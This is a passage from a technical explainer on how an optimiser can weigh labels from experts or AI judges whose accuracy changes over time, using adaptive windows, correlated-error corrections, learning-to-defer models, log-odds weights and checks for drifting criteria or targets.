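| Window of 128 | 59.9% |
| Window of 1,024 | 62.3% |
| Window of 4,096 | 59.3% |
| All past votes | 55.5% |
| Adaptive window | 62.5% |

Estimating accuracies from all past votes did five percentage points worse than weighting the labellers equally, which supports forgetting in this setting. But every fixed window of 128 images or fewer also did worse than equal weights, because accuracy estimates based on so few votes are too noisy. The adaptive window's lead over the best fixed one was within the margin of error, but it didn't require anyone to know in advance that 1,024 images was a good length.

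### When labellers make the same mistakes

Agreement reveals accuracy only if the labellers' errors are independent. Suppose three labellers are each right 70% of the time, but a shared mistaken theory makes all three wrong on the same fifth of the items. On the remaining items they are right 87.5% of the time, independently. The expected product for each pair is

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.75² = 0.65

With fully independent errors it would be 0.16. The method would estimate their accuracy at 90% instead of 70%.

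Experts with similar training may well share a theory of this kind, as most of Xu and colleagues' battery specialists did in the polymer task. AI judges also share errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, classify how pairs of sentences relate to each other. Their errors overlapped so much that on the main data set the nine votes were equivalent to only 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independence would predict fewer than one. On that data set, a standard method for estimating accuracies without correct answers got 70.7% of items right, against 72.0% for a simple majority vote, although it did slightly better than the vote on another data set. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would be equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, so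 human errors overlap too, but less.

If a long shift tires all the labellers at once, the method can still detect the decline as long as their errors stay independent. For example, if three labellers fall from an accuracy of 0.9 to 0.7, each product drops from 0.64 to 0.16. But tired people may also start making the same mistakes. If all three begin to accept nearly everything, their agreement and estimated accuracy both approach 100%, even though their true accuracy is only about 50% if half the mixtures are poor.

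Mazzetto and colleagues assume that labellers' errors are independent given the correct answer. This isn't enough for the product formula, because the labellers in this example, who accept everything, satisfy it. The formula holds only if each labeller is also about equally accurate on good and poor items, which Bonald and Combes build into their model.

Labellers must also be better than chance. If a new material lowers all three labellers' accuracy from 0.9 to 0.1, every product is still 0.64, because two labellers who are usually wrong agree as often as two who are usually right. The method would keep its long window and continue to report 90%. It also gets a single below-chance labeller wrong, because the algorithm always takes the positive square root. If one labeller's accuracy falls to 0.3 while the others stay at 0.9, the algorithm estimates 0.7 and gives that labeller's mostly wrong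 votes a positive weight. Bonald and Combes add a step that identifies such a labeller from their frequent disagreement with the rest, as long as the labellers' average accuracy is above one half.

Some methods can partly correct for shared errors. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) models AI judges' scores as a mixture of true quality and hidden common causes, such as a preference for long answers. It uses the correlations between scores to separate the two, and reports up to 26.8% less error than existing methods across 12 benchmarks. By default, the method treats the strongest influence shared by the judges as quality. If fatigue or a popular theory affected the votes more than quality did, the method would mistake that influence for quality, unless a small set of items with trusted ratings corrected the choice.

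Mazzetto and colleagues also describe a variant that allows any pattern of shared errors. It uses the adaptive window only to track agreement, then searches for a subset of labellers whose majority vote has a limited worst-case error. The designer has to supply a minimum accuracy for each labeller, so the variant no longer estimates the labellers' accuracies, which the optimiser needs.

### Why one expert is not enough

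A single chemist gives no product, and two labellers give only one, which cannot determine two accuracies. A product of 0.64 could come from two labellers who are each right 90% of the time, or from one who is always right and another who is right 82% of the time.

Asking the chemist the same question twice does not solve the problem, because it measures only consistency, and a chemist with a mistaken theory can give the same wrong answer both times. The surrogate model of the chemist's opinions cannot act as a second labeller either, because it learned from the chemist's labels and reproduces their errors.

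A laboratory could ask three chemists to judge every mixture, but this would take many queries. If the chemists each had an accuracy of 0.9 and one declined to 0.7, the rule would need about 500 mixtures to detect the decline, by the calculation used above. Those mixtures would require 1,500 label queries, which is more than a full working week of the chemists' time.

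## Predicting the labeller's reliability from its record

The laboratory eventually measures some of the mixtures that the chemist has judged, so the optimiser can compare the results with the chemist's labels and record when the chemist was right. This record can reveal a decline in accuracy even when there are no other chemists' labels to compare. The optimiser can then treat the chemist's accuracy as a hidden state, a changing quantity that it has to infer. It can keep every label and weight each one by the chemist's estimated accuracy when they gave it, regardless of the label's age.

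### A hidden accuracy that moves a little at each step

*A Probabilistic Framework to Learn from Multiple Annotators with Time-Varying Accuracy* (Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider, 2010) uses a particle filter, which represents a hidden quantity by a large set of weighted guesses. For one labeller, such a filter works in three steps.

1. Each guess is a possible value of the labeller's current accuracy. Before every new label, each guess moves by a small random amount, because the accuracy may have changed.
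2. After the label, the filter multiplies the weight of each guess by the probability that the guess gave to the outcome.
3. The weighted average of the guesses is the new estimate.

If guesses of 90% and 60% for the labeller's accuracy have equal weight, the estimate is 75%. A wrong label multiplies their weights by 0.1 and 0.4, the probabilities of an error under each guess, and the estimate falls to 66%. If the next label is correct, the estimate rises to 68%.

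Donmez and colleagues use the estimates to decide which annotators to ask next. Their method did better than asking every annotator about every item and taking the majority vote. It also tracked the annotators' accuracies without access to the correct answers, which a filter for a single chemist could not do.

With small random steps, such a filter behaves much like a discounted average of past outcomes. If the chemist's accuracy is near 80% and typically moves by one percentage point per label, the newest outcome gets a weight of about 0.01/0.4, or 0.025, where 0.4 is the standard deviation of a single right-or-wrong outcome. That corresponds to a discount factor of 0.975 and an effective sample of about 80 outcomes. The filter therefore forgets old evidence about accuracy, but not the labels themselves. To do better than a discount, a model has to include some knowledge of how accuracy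 tends to change.

Jung, Park and Lease (2014), in *Predicting Next Label Quality*, point out that the 2010 filter had been tested only in simulation, and that its random steps fit real crowd workers poorly. They use a more general rule:

x_t = c + φ·x_(t−1) + noise, with P(correct label) = S(x_t)

The random-step model is the special case c = 0 and φ = 1. When φ is between 0 and 1, accuracy drifts back towards a usual level, S(c/(1 − φ)). For example, a worker with c = 0.1 and φ = 0.9 who starts at x = −1 is initially 27% accurate. Without noise, their accuracy rises to about 58% after ten labels and approaches 73% in the long run.

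Jung and colleagues tested the model on people who had judged whether web pages were relevant to search queries. The model learned from each worker's first ten outcomes and then predicted the later ones in turn. By one of three measures, it predicted better than the worker's running accuracy for all but seven workers. Skipping the least certain predictions raised the model's accuracy from 65% to 82%, but didn't improve the predictions made from running accuracy. A running accuracy counts all past outcomes equally, so the test doesn't show that the model would beat an accuracy computed over a well-chosen window of recent outcomes. The model also required a record of whether each earlier label was correct.

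### When to rely on the expert

Mou and colleagues instead use an expert's record to decide whether a program should classify an item itself or defer to the expert. At each time step, the ideal rule is to defer if the expert is at least as likely to be right as the program's best answer. If the program's best diagnosis has an 85% chance of being right, the program should defer to a fresh radiologist who would be right 92% of the time, but not to a tired one who would be right 78% of the time.

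Tracking the expert's accuracy helps only if a change in that accuracy alters which of the two is more reliable. If the radiologist's accuracy fell from 98% to 90%, deferring would still be correct throughout, and a rule that ignored time would do equally well in this case. Similarly, for an optimiser, a decline in the chemist's accuracy matters only if it changes which mixture the laboratory tests.

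The program is a neural network with one output for each possible answer and another for "defer". Training raises the output for the correct answer, and raises the "defer" output whenever the expert was right. With enough data, the outputs become proportional to the probabilities in the ideal rule, so choosing the largest output gives the same decision as that rule.

Mou and colleagues compare three versions:

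- The baseline pools all the training data and learns one deferral rule without regard to time.
- The per-step version learns a separate deferral rule for each position in the sequence, such as the 30th image of a session. It receives no information about the expert's recent answers.
- The recurrent version carries a summary of earlier steps forward. At each step, the summary takes in the new item and whether the expert's last observed answer was correct.

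All three need an expert's answer for every training item. No existing data set provided this for experts whose accuracy changed, so Mou and colleagues simulated the experts. A laboratory with a few hundred labels from one chemist could not train such a network in the same way.

### Images with three simulated annotators

The main test used sequences of 50 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. The simulated experts followed accuracy curves taken from three real annotators. One annotator was nearly perfect until their accuracy collapsed late in the session, one had a brief lapse and recovered, and one declined more mildly in the second half. The table shows the share of final answers that were correct, whether they came from the program or the expert.

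| Version | Late collapse | Brief lapse | Mild decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, ignores time | 90.4% | 91.5% | 93.9% |
| Per-step | 93.8% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| Recurrent | 93.7% | 93.7% | 94.8% |
| Recurrent, feedback withheld | 93.3% | 93.6% | 94.8% |

Both new versions beat the baseline by about 0.9 to 3.5 percentage points, with the largest gain for the expert whose accuracy collapsed. However, the per-step version, which never saw the expert's record, did as well as the recurrent one. Withholding feedback made the recurrent version at most 0.36 points worse, with a standard error of 0.21. Most of the benefit therefore came from learning in advance when the expert would be unreliable.

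That is a serious limitation, because the simulated expert's lapses came at the same point in every sequence. A real annotator's attention may lapse at different points in different sessions.

Mou and colleagues also replayed the annotators' actual answers, 200 from each. The recurrent version gained 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points over the baseline, although the last gain could be due to chance. This is good evidence that the method works on real answers, which depend on how difficult each image is. But the accuracy curve used in training came from the same 200 answers, so the result doesn't show that the method can predict how an annotator will do in a new session.

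### X-rays and abusive posts

The second test used CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays, and the task was to detect whether each of 14 findings was present. The measure was AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen image with a finding gets a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the program deferred, the expert's yes-or-no answer served as the score.

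With a separate model for each weekday, average AUROC was 0.792 for the baseline, 0.837 for the per-step version and 0.836 for the recurrent version. With an expert modelled on emergency-department staff, the averages were 0.774, 0.807 and 0.806, respectively. When one model covered the whole week, the recurrent version scored slightly lower than the per-step version, with 0.795 against 0.804 in the emergency setting.

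Mou and colleagues simulated the radiologist's drift in these tests. They took its shape from a study of tiredness among radiology residents and scaled it to accuracies between 69.5% and 88.5%, a range measured for individual radiologists. Drift within that range was too small to change the deferral decisions, so they enlarged the swings within each day sixfold, or threefold for the emergency department, which produced accuracies from about 50% to 100%. They describe this as a stress test. With drift of a realistic size, the gain might be close to zero.

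The third test asked the program to sort 24,783 Twitter posts into hate speech, merely offensive posts and neither, in sequences of ten. The simulated experts followed three invented curves:

| Expert's accuracy over ten posts | Baseline | Per-step | Recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady decline from 100% to 55% | 90.7% | 91.6% | 92.1% |
| Warm-up from 85% to 99%, then fatigue to 60% | 91.1% | 92.4% | 92.5% |
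| Practice, from 65% to 94% | 93.0% | 93.4% | 93.9% |

The recurrent version performed best on every curve, including the one for an expert who improved. Every curve crossed the program's accuracy of about 88%, which created the switches in reliability that the method requires. None of the experiments tested a rule that estimates the expert's accuracy from a sliding window of recent outcomes, so they don't show that a recurrent network is better than simple forgetting.

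### When the expert departs from the pattern

Feedback should matter more when the expert does something that training did not cover. To test this, Mou and colleagues lowered the simulated annotators' accuracy by up to 15 percentage points for five steps at a time, without retraining the program. The table shows gains in percentage points. The last two columns show gains during the 15-point drop.

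| Annotator | Gain from feedback, no drop | Gain from feedback, 15-point drop | Recurrent over baseline | Per-step over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late collapse | 0.37 | 0.58 | 2.43 | 2.80 |
| Brief lapse | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.74 | 1.38 |
| Mild decline | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Feedback became more useful when the expert's accuracy dropped unexpectedly. But the per-step version, which cannot detect such a drop, still did at least as well as the recurrent one. The recurrent version seems to have some other weakness that feedback does not make up for.

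Longer sessions gave a similar result. The program had trained on sequences of 50 images, and Mou and colleagues added ten more. Over those ten, the labeller's accuracy stayed level or shifted by up to 10 points. The per-step version reused its last rule for the added images and beat the baseline in every case. The recurrent version stayed far ahead of the baseline for the labeller whose accuracy collapsed, but fell as much as 1.6 points below it for the one whose accuracy declined mildly.

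Delaying the feedback did more damage than introducing errors into it. For the annotator whose accuracy collapsed, the benefit of feedback fell from 0.36 to 0.15 points when it arrived only every ten steps. The benefit was still 0.27 points when 30% of the outcomes were reversed at random, and 0.25 when only a quarter were revealed. A chemist's optimiser would face much longer delays. By the time lab results showed that Monday afternoon's labels were poor, the chemist would have recovered.

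### Unobserved recoveries and unmeasured rejections

The program learns whether the expert was right only on the cases it defers to the expert. If it stops deferring because the expert seems tired, it gets no new evidence, and the last observed outcome stays in its record. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that such a program cannot detect when the expert recovers, and suggest deferring occasionally just to gather feedback.

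Those checks reduce accuracy while the expert is tired. Suppose the program is right 85% of the time and the expert's accuracy has fallen to 60%. Deferring one case in 20 to the expert as a check then lowers overall accuracy by 1.25 percentage points. Once the expert has returned to 90%, the program needs about 11 checks, or 220 cases, to detect the recovery with reasonable confidence. More frequent checks would reveal it sooner but lower accuracy further until the expert recovers.

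An optimiser also has little evidence about whether rejections were correct, because the laboratory usually measures only accepted mixtures. A tired chemist who rejected nearly everything, including the best mixtures, might still have a clean record on the few they accepted. To detect the wrong rejections, the laboratory would have to test some rejected mixtures. Even with 40 checked labels, an estimated accuracy of 80% would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points, assuming the chemist's accuracy stayed constant.

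### Counting how much work the labeller has done

If tiredness causes the decline, an optimiser could predict it from the number of queries the chemist has already answered, without knowing any correct answers. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, apply this idea to a program that defers some cases to an expert. They assume that the expert's accuracy first rises during a warm-up period and then falls along an S-shaped curve. Only deferred cases add to the expert's workload, one unit each.

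In one of Zhang and colleagues' example curves, applied to a session of 100 cases, the expert's accuracy starts at 90% and rises to 100% after the program has deferred five cases to them. It then falls to 96% after 20 deferrals and 73% after 60. Asking the expert about an easy case can therefore make their later answers worse, so the program should save the expert for hard cases. Zhang and colleagues train the program by reinforcement learning to maximise accuracy over the whole session while keeping the expert's workload within set limits.

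The curve also shows why a label's age can be a poor guide to whether to keep it. If the expert answered 60 queries in one session, the first 20 labels would be about 96% accurate on average and the last 20 about 77%. A window of the 20 most recent labels would therefore keep only the least accurate ones.

Zhang and colleagues report higher accuracy than earlier deferral methods on four image collections, including with simulated experts whose fatigue curves were not in the training data. But the simulations assume that fatigue follows the chosen type of curve, with no recovery during a session, even after a break, and a full recovery before the next session.

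*Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025) combines the two kinds of evidence, ranking annotators by their past accuracy, mood and fatigue to choose who should label each item. This reduced labelling errors compared with a version that ignored mood and fatigue, and improved the model trained on the labels by a smaller amount. These annotators were also simulated, so the result depends on how well the simulation represents mood and fatigue.

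### A labeller who learns from the results

Fatigue models don't describe a chemist who changes their mind after seeing the measurements. Xu and colleagues suggest treating this as learning by gradient steps, in which each new result shifts the chemist's belief g in the direction that makes the result less surprising. If the laboratory measures y for mixture x, the proposed rule is

new g = old g + κ·∇ ln p(y | x, g)

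Here p is the probability of the result if the chemist's belief were true, ∇ is the gradient with respect to g, and κ sets how fast the chemist learns. If the measurement noise is normally distributed, the belief about that mixture moves by a fixed fraction of the difference between the result and the chemist's expectation. Beliefs about similar mixtures move in the same direction, but less.

Suppose the chemist starts with g = 1.5 for a good mixture, which means an 82% chance of rejecting it. The measurement corresponds to −1.5 on the same scale, and each result moves g 30% of the way towards that value. The belief g falls to 0.6 after one result, −0.03 after two and −0.47 after three, so the chance of rejection falls to 65%, 49% and 38%.

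With this model, old labels remain useful after the chemist's beliefs have changed. The optimiser has a record of which results the chemist had seen before giving each label. For any starting belief and learning rate, it can calculate what the chemist would have believed at the time and how probable the label was. It can then look for the values that best explain the whole record. The model could explain both twenty early rejections and the twenty acceptances that followed, instead of averaging them into a belief the chemist never held.

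The gradient model would need different proofs and experiments from COBOL's, and no one seems to have published a test of it yet. The closest recent work is probably *In-Context Black-Box Optimization with Unreliable Feedback* (2026), in which an optimiser learns from many tasks how to interpret an expert source that may not be useful. It focuses on differences in reliability between tasks, whereas the gradient model describes one expert changing during a single search.

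The gradient model would also need changes before an optimiser could use it. In COBOL, g determines the chance of rejection, but the learning rule treats it as a prediction of the measured quantity, so the optimiser would need a way to convert between the two scales. The model also assumes that the chemist always shifts their beliefs towards each result. A chemist who blamed a surprising result on a faulty test cell would learn more slowly than predicted, and one who was getting tired would become less accurate without any change in belief.

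## Whether old labels mislead or are only less informative

An optimiser can go wrong by dropping old labels that were merely noisy, or by keeping old labels that were systematically wrong. Which mistake does more harm depends on the kind of change between the old and new labels, as well as its speed.

### One question and 120 labels

Suppose the optimiser has 120 independent labels for whether one mixture is worth testing. The chemist gave the first 100 as a novice, with an accuracy of 60%, and the last 20 with an accuracy of 90%. In practice, the labels would not all be for one mixture, but labels on very similar mixtures have much the same effect on a surrogate model.

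The table shows how many wrong answers each rule gives per million such questions, counting a tie as half an error. In the last column, the only change is that the early labels are right just 40% of the time.

| Rule | Errors per million, early accuracy 60% | Errors per million, early accuracy 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of the last 5 | 8,560 | 8,560 |
| Majority of all 120 | 260 | 654,000 |
| Majority of the last 40 | 140 | 10,900 |
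| Majority of the last 20 | 4 | 4 |
| All 120, with log-odds weights | 0.3 | 0.3 |

When early labels are 60% accurate, a simple majority of all the labels is wrong about 30 times less often than a majority of the last five, but about 65 times more often than a majority of the last 20. A window has to hold at least 13 labels to beat keeping everything. Enough early labels can also make up for their lower accuracy. With more than roughly 320 of them instead of 100, a simple majority of all the labels would beat the last 20 alone.

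When early labels are 40% accurate, the same majority vote is wrong about 65% of the time, and extra early labels raise that error rate. On average the early period contributes 60 wrong votes and 40 right ones, and the 20 good labels do not make up the difference. The correct weights perform best in both columns.

### Why log-odds weights are the best

The log-odds weight of a label with accuracy p is

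w = ln(p/(1 − p))

The rule adds the weights of the "accept" labels, subtracts those of the "reject" labels, and accepts if the total is positive. An "accept" label is p/(1 − p) times as likely if the mixture is good as if it is poor. For independent labels these ratios multiply, so their logarithms add, and the total is positive when the labels together are more likely if the mixture is good. If good and poor were equally likely beforehand, no other rule has a lower chance of error. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit this result to a 1982 paper by Nitzan and Paroush.

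An early label with 60% accuracy has a weight of 0.41 and a recent one with 90% accuracy has a weight of 2.20, so each recent label counts as much as 5.4 early ones. Berend and Kontorovich prove that the error is small exactly when the sum of (p − ½)·w over all the labels is large, where p is a label's accuracy and w is its weight. An early label adds 0.04 to this sum and a recent one adds 0.88. The 100 early labels together add less than five recent ones would, but including them still cuts the error by a factor of more than ten.

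Weak labels are useful because they can settle a disagreement between good ones. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) illustrates this with two good voters, who are each right 90% of the time, and three weak voters, who are each right 60% of the time. A simple majority of the five is right 87.7% of the time, less often than one good voter alone. If each good voter counts three times as much as a weak one, the group is right 92.7% of the time.

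The term (p − ½)·w is never negative, because both factors change sign at one half. A label with 40% accuracy has a weight of −0.41, so the rule treats "accept" as weak evidence for "reject" and does exactly as well as it would with a 60% accurate label. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) gives an example with one voter who is right 60% of the time and another who is right 10% of the time. The log-odds rule always chooses the opposite of the second voter's answer, and is right 90% of the time. This works only because the question has two possible answers. With ten, knowing that a voter is usually wrong would not reveal which of the other nine is right.

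However, the weights have to account for the early labels being worse than chance. If the optimiser assumes an early accuracy of 60% when it was really 40%, the weighted rule makes about 470 errors per million, some 120 times as many as it would make by dropping the early labels.

An optimiser that can keep or drop labels but not weight them should choose by accuracy instead of age. In *Learning from Data of Variable Quality*, Crammer, Kearns and Wortman show that when the error rate of each batch of labels is known, the best bound on the trained model's error comes from pooling the cleanest batches up to some cutoff. In one simulation with 12 batches, their method kept the eight cleanest, which held 3,670 of the 15,170 labels and had error rates of 10% or less. The method would keep the latest batches from a chemist who steadily improves, as a sliding window does, but the oldest batches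 from one who tires.

### More noise leaves the boundary where it was

In the sigmoid model, the chance of rejection is S(a·ρ), where ρ runs from −3 for the best mixture to 3 for the worst. As long as a is positive, this chance is below 50% for mixtures in the better half of the range and above 50% for those in the worse half. Lowering a from 2 to 0.5 flattens the curve, but it still crosses 50% at ρ = 0.

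Pooling labels from the two periods therefore cannot reverse the chemist's verdict on any mixture, because the average of two numbers below one half is also below one half. For a mixture at ρ = −1.5, the chance of rejection is 5% in the good period and 32% in the tired period. Pooling equal numbers of labels from each period gives 18%, which still favours acceptance. On the scale of the belief g, the good period alone gives −3 and the pooled labels give about −1.5, so the optimiser's estimate has the right sign but about half the size.

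Random label errors need not change which class an ordinary classifier should predict. If someone flips 30% of all labels at random, an item that was labelled positive with probability q is now labelled positive with probability 0.3 + 0.4q, which is above one half exactly when q is. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (2018) gives conditions under which a support vector machine, a standard classifier, approaches the best possible error at the same rate with label noise as without it.

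Pooling every label at full weight is safe against reversal here, but it can still put mixtures in the wrong order. Suppose the chemist judges the best mixture only when tired, with a = 0.5, and a poorer one at ρ = −1.5 only when fresh, with a = 2. The chemist then rejects the best mixture 18% of the time and the poorer one 5% of the time, so the poorer one looks better. This matters in optimisation, where the goal is to find the best mixture and not just an acceptable one.

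If the optimiser knows the coefficient a_t at the time of each label, a small change to the log-likelihood corrects the problem:

ℓ(h) = Σ [y·a_t·h(x) − ln(1 + e^(a_t·h(x)))]

Here y is 1 for "reject" and 0 for "accept", and h is the part of the chemist's belief that stays the same while a_t changes. This is another form of log-odds weighting, because the chemist's accuracy on a mixture is S(a·|ρ|), which has log-odds a·|ρ|. A label given at a = 2 therefore gets four times the weight of one given at a = 0.5. A negative a_t reverses the label's effect.

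The model also helps interpret the brief trial in which Xu and colleagues found no significant benefit from a window. Their simulated labeller's coefficient stayed between 0 and 2, so the old labels were noisier but never systematically wrong. Forgetting helps least in this case, and the trial did not test a labeller who starts with a mistaken theory.

### When the boundary itself moves

Real people can change in ways other than becoming more or less noisy. Psychologists distinguish between sensitivity (how well a person can tell targets from other items) and the criterion (how much evidence the person needs before reporting a target). In the sigmoid model, sensitivity corresponds roughly to a and the criterion to the point where the curve crosses 50%.

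*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, such as looking for weapons in baggage scans. When targets went from about half of all trials to 30% or fewer, people became much less willing to report a target. Their criterion moved by 1.80 standard deviations, although there were signs that small studies exaggerate the shift. Sensitivity did not change significantly. The shift was larger when people learned after each trial whether they had been right. In some related tasks without feedback, people instead began to count more items as members of the rare category.

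Something similar could happen late in a search, when the chemist sees few poor mixtures and might start to reject ones that would have passed earlier. That is a guess, since none of these studies involved chemists. If a stays at 2 but the boundary moves from ρ = 0 to ρ = −1, the chance of rejection rises from 27% to 73% for a mixture at −0.5, but only from 0.2% to 1.8% for the best mixture. Old and new labels conflict only between the two boundaries, and the order of the mixtures is unchanged. An optimiser looking for the single best mixture could probably keep the old labels, but one that had to list every acceptable mixture could not simply pool them with the new ones.

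### When the target has moved

If the laboratory decides that the battery must work at −20 °C, the old labels are correct answers to a different question. Neither a small positive weight nor a negative one represents them properly. Suppose the new requirement reverses the correct answer for 30% of mixtures, and the chemist is right 90% of the time before and after the change. An old label then has a 66% chance of matching the new correct answer (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1).

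Treating these as ordinary labels with 66% accuracy would be a serious mistake, because their errors are not independent. If this mixture is one of the 30% whose answer changed, nearly all its old labels are wrong. A thousand old labels can establish the old answer beyond doubt, but the chance that the new answer is the same is still only 70%. Their combined log-odds weight can therefore never exceed ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. A single new label has a weight of 2.20, so it should override any number of old ones. If the errors were independent, with the same 66% accuracy, a hundred old labels would have an expected total weight of about 21, and it would take ten new labels to outweigh them.

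The case for forgetting is strongest when old labels mislead, and it does not depend on how fast the target moved. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) tests this case by changing the correct labels while keeping a system's candidate predictions fixed. Late accuracy fell from 72.2% to 22.5%, and discounting the old counts raised it to 67.7%.

When the laboratory knows what has changed, it can do better than discard all its old labels. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (2026) covers targets that people explicitly redefine, for example by changing a threshold. Its method relabels stored items automatically where the new rule allows, uses supervision for ambiguous cases and keeps what is still valid. The chemist might only need to reconsider mixtures whose solvents behave differently in the cold.

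A labeller can also change their criteria without saying so. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes developers who revised their criteria for a language model's answers as they graded them. It compares the developers to teachers who adjust a marking scheme as they read more work, and suggests having people reassess earlier answers after such a revision. Grades given before the revision may have been careful and correct by the criteria used at the time.

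### Unknown accuracies and unknown window lengths

Supporters of keeping old labels can reply that the window of 20 does better only because someone knew where the good labels began. A window of five makes over 2,000 times as many errors, and the designer of a real system rarely knows the right length. Supporters of forgetting can reply that log-odds weights need accuracies, which the designer knows just as rarely. Berend and Kontorovich confirm that no rule is best for every possible set of accuracies once the optimiser has to estimate them.

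Weights can be quite inaccurate without doing much harm, as long as their signs are right. When only a few test questions are available, Berend and Kontorovich suggest the weight p − ½, where p is the estimated accuracy. With the true accuracies of 60% and 90%, those weights would be 0.1 and 0.4, and the error would rise only from 0.34 to 0.43 per million, far below the 470 per million caused by a wrong sign.

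Whether to keep the early labels therefore depends on how likely they are to have been better than chance. Suppose the early accuracy in the 120-label example might have been 40% instead of 60%. If the probability of this exceeds about 1.3%, even the window of five makes fewer errors on average than a majority of all the labels. If it exceeds about 0.8%, dropping the early labels is better than giving them the weight suited to 60% accuracy. Xu and colleagues' specialists picked worse than random on two of their four tasks, so 1% seems too low for unfamiliar materials. Keeping the early labels is easier to defend for a routine task with an experienced chemist.

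### Data that would tell the cases apart

Asking the chemist the same question twice can distinguish several of these changes without any measurements. The table shows how often the two answers would agree if the chemist does not remember the first.

| What changed | Both answers early | Both recent | One early, one recent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less noise: accuracy rises from 60% to 90% | 52% | 82% | 58% |
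| Mildly mistaken theory dropped: 40% to 90% | 52% | 82% | 42% |
| Badly mistaken theory dropped: 10% to 90% | 82% | 82% | 18% |
| Target moved for 30% of mixtures, accuracy 90% throughout | 82% | 82% | 63% |

Comparing early answers with recent ones barely distinguishes a reduction in noise from a moved target, because the answers agree 58% of the time in the first case and 63% in the second. Repeating questions within the early period separates the two clearly, with agreement of 52% for a reduction in noise and 82% for a moved target. The optimiser can only collect these repeats during the early period. Reliably telling 58% agreement from 42% would take about 100 repeated questions.

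If the target moved for every mixture, the agreement rates would match those for a badly mistaken theory, so the optimiser could distinguish the two only by using items with known answers. To tell with 95% confidence whether the early accuracy was 60% or 40%, it needs measured answers for about 65 early items, but to tell 90% from 10% it needs only three. The most harmful labels therefore take the fewest measurements to detect, and three measurements are practical even if each takes a week.

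The error rate alone is a poor substitute for these checks. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) warns that a detector that uses only the error rate may be unable to distinguish faulty input data from a real change in the correct answers, although the two call for different responses. Such detectors also need time because, according to the review *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), the new situation has to stay stable for a while before anyone can distinguish it from noise.

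The chemist's test mixtures should also include some that are only slightly too poor to accept, because obvious cases would not reveal a small movement of the boundary. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, point out that a falling detection rate can come from lower sensitivity or from a stricter criterion, and that many common tasks produce too few false alarms to tell which. A review, *The vigilance decrement*, describes an experiment that solved this problem. Participants had to respond to words for four-legged creatures, and for one group the other words included some for creatures without four legs. When the researchers analysed only the responses to these lures and to the real targets, the apparent loss of sensitivity disappeared and the shift in criterion remained.

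## What forgetting costs in extra questions

An optimiser that drops old labels has to replace them, and each replacement takes some of the chemist's time. Researchers who study forgetting rarely count these replacements. According to the review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), most work on optimising changing functions has focused on theoretical guarantees about regret. Xu and colleagues did count label queries, and found that the number rose when they tried a window.

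### A five-label window in COBOL

Xu and colleagues simulated a labeller whose accuracy coefficient *a* rises during the search from 0 (random) towards 2. They used learning rates of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and compared a version of COBOL that keeps every label with one that keeps only the last five. Keeping only five labels slightly lowered simple regret at first, by an amount that varied with the learning rate. It also markedly increased the number of label queries, because a model with so few labels is more uncertain. They judged the gain too small to include this change in their main method.

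This is weak evidence about forgetting in general. The curves are averages of ten runs, and Xu and colleagues left out the error bars to make the plot easier to read, so the small early gain could be due to chance. They tested only one window length and only labellers who improve. With a labeller who tires, the same window would have kept the least accurate labels.

There is also some doubt about how the labeller's accuracy changed. The paper gives the formula

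a = 2(1 − e^(−α/n))

where α is the learning rate and n is the number of laboratory measurements so far. This falls as n grows, although the text and the plot describe a labeller who improves. Multiplying by n instead of dividing by it would match the description:

| Learning rate α | Printed formula, n = 1 | Printed formula, n = 50 | With α·n, n = 1 | With α·n, n = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
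| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.004 | 0.19 | 1.99 |
| 1 | 1.26 | 0.04 | 1.26 | 2.00 |

A misprint seems the most likely explanation. If the simulation used the printed formula, the labeller got worse, and it would be hard to explain why a window of recent labels helped.

Even with the corrected formula, forgetting old labels could help only a little in this trial. At the fastest learning rate, *a* reaches 1.9 after three measurements, so there are few poor labels to drop. At the slowest, *a* rises only from 0.66 to 0.79 between the 40th and 50th measurements, so the labels the window drops are almost as good as the ones it keeps.

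### Why the questions don't die out

A toy calculation shows why the number of queries rose. Suppose the optimiser's uncertainty about the chemist's opinion is 1/√n when it uses n labels, and it queries the chemist whenever the uncertainty exceeds 0.2. If it keeps every label, it stops after 25 queries, because 1/√25 = 0.2. If it keeps a window of only five labels, the uncertainty never falls below 1/√5, or about 0.45, so it queries the chemist at every step of the search.

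Now suppose each label expires after 100 steps. The optimiser sends the labeller 25 questions in the first 25 steps and then stops. Just after step 100 the first labels expire, and it has to send 25 more. Over 1,000 steps it sends ten rounds of 25 questions, or 250 in total.

| Rule | Queries in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Keep every label | 25 |
| Keep the last 5 labels | 1,000 |
| Keep the last 25 labels | 25 |
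| Keep labels for 100 steps | 250 |
| Discount labels by 0.99 per step | about 275 |

The figure for the discount counts a label with weight 0.5 as half a label.

The window of 25 labels needs few extra questions here, but it never forgets a label. A count-based window drops an old label only when a new one arrives, and the optimiser stops querying the chemist once the window is full. The same 25 labels then stay in use indefinitely, even if the chemist's opinions change completely. In a real search, one window has to cover many different mixtures. Labels for one family of solvents push out those for another, so the optimiser has to query the chemist again whenever it returns to the first family.

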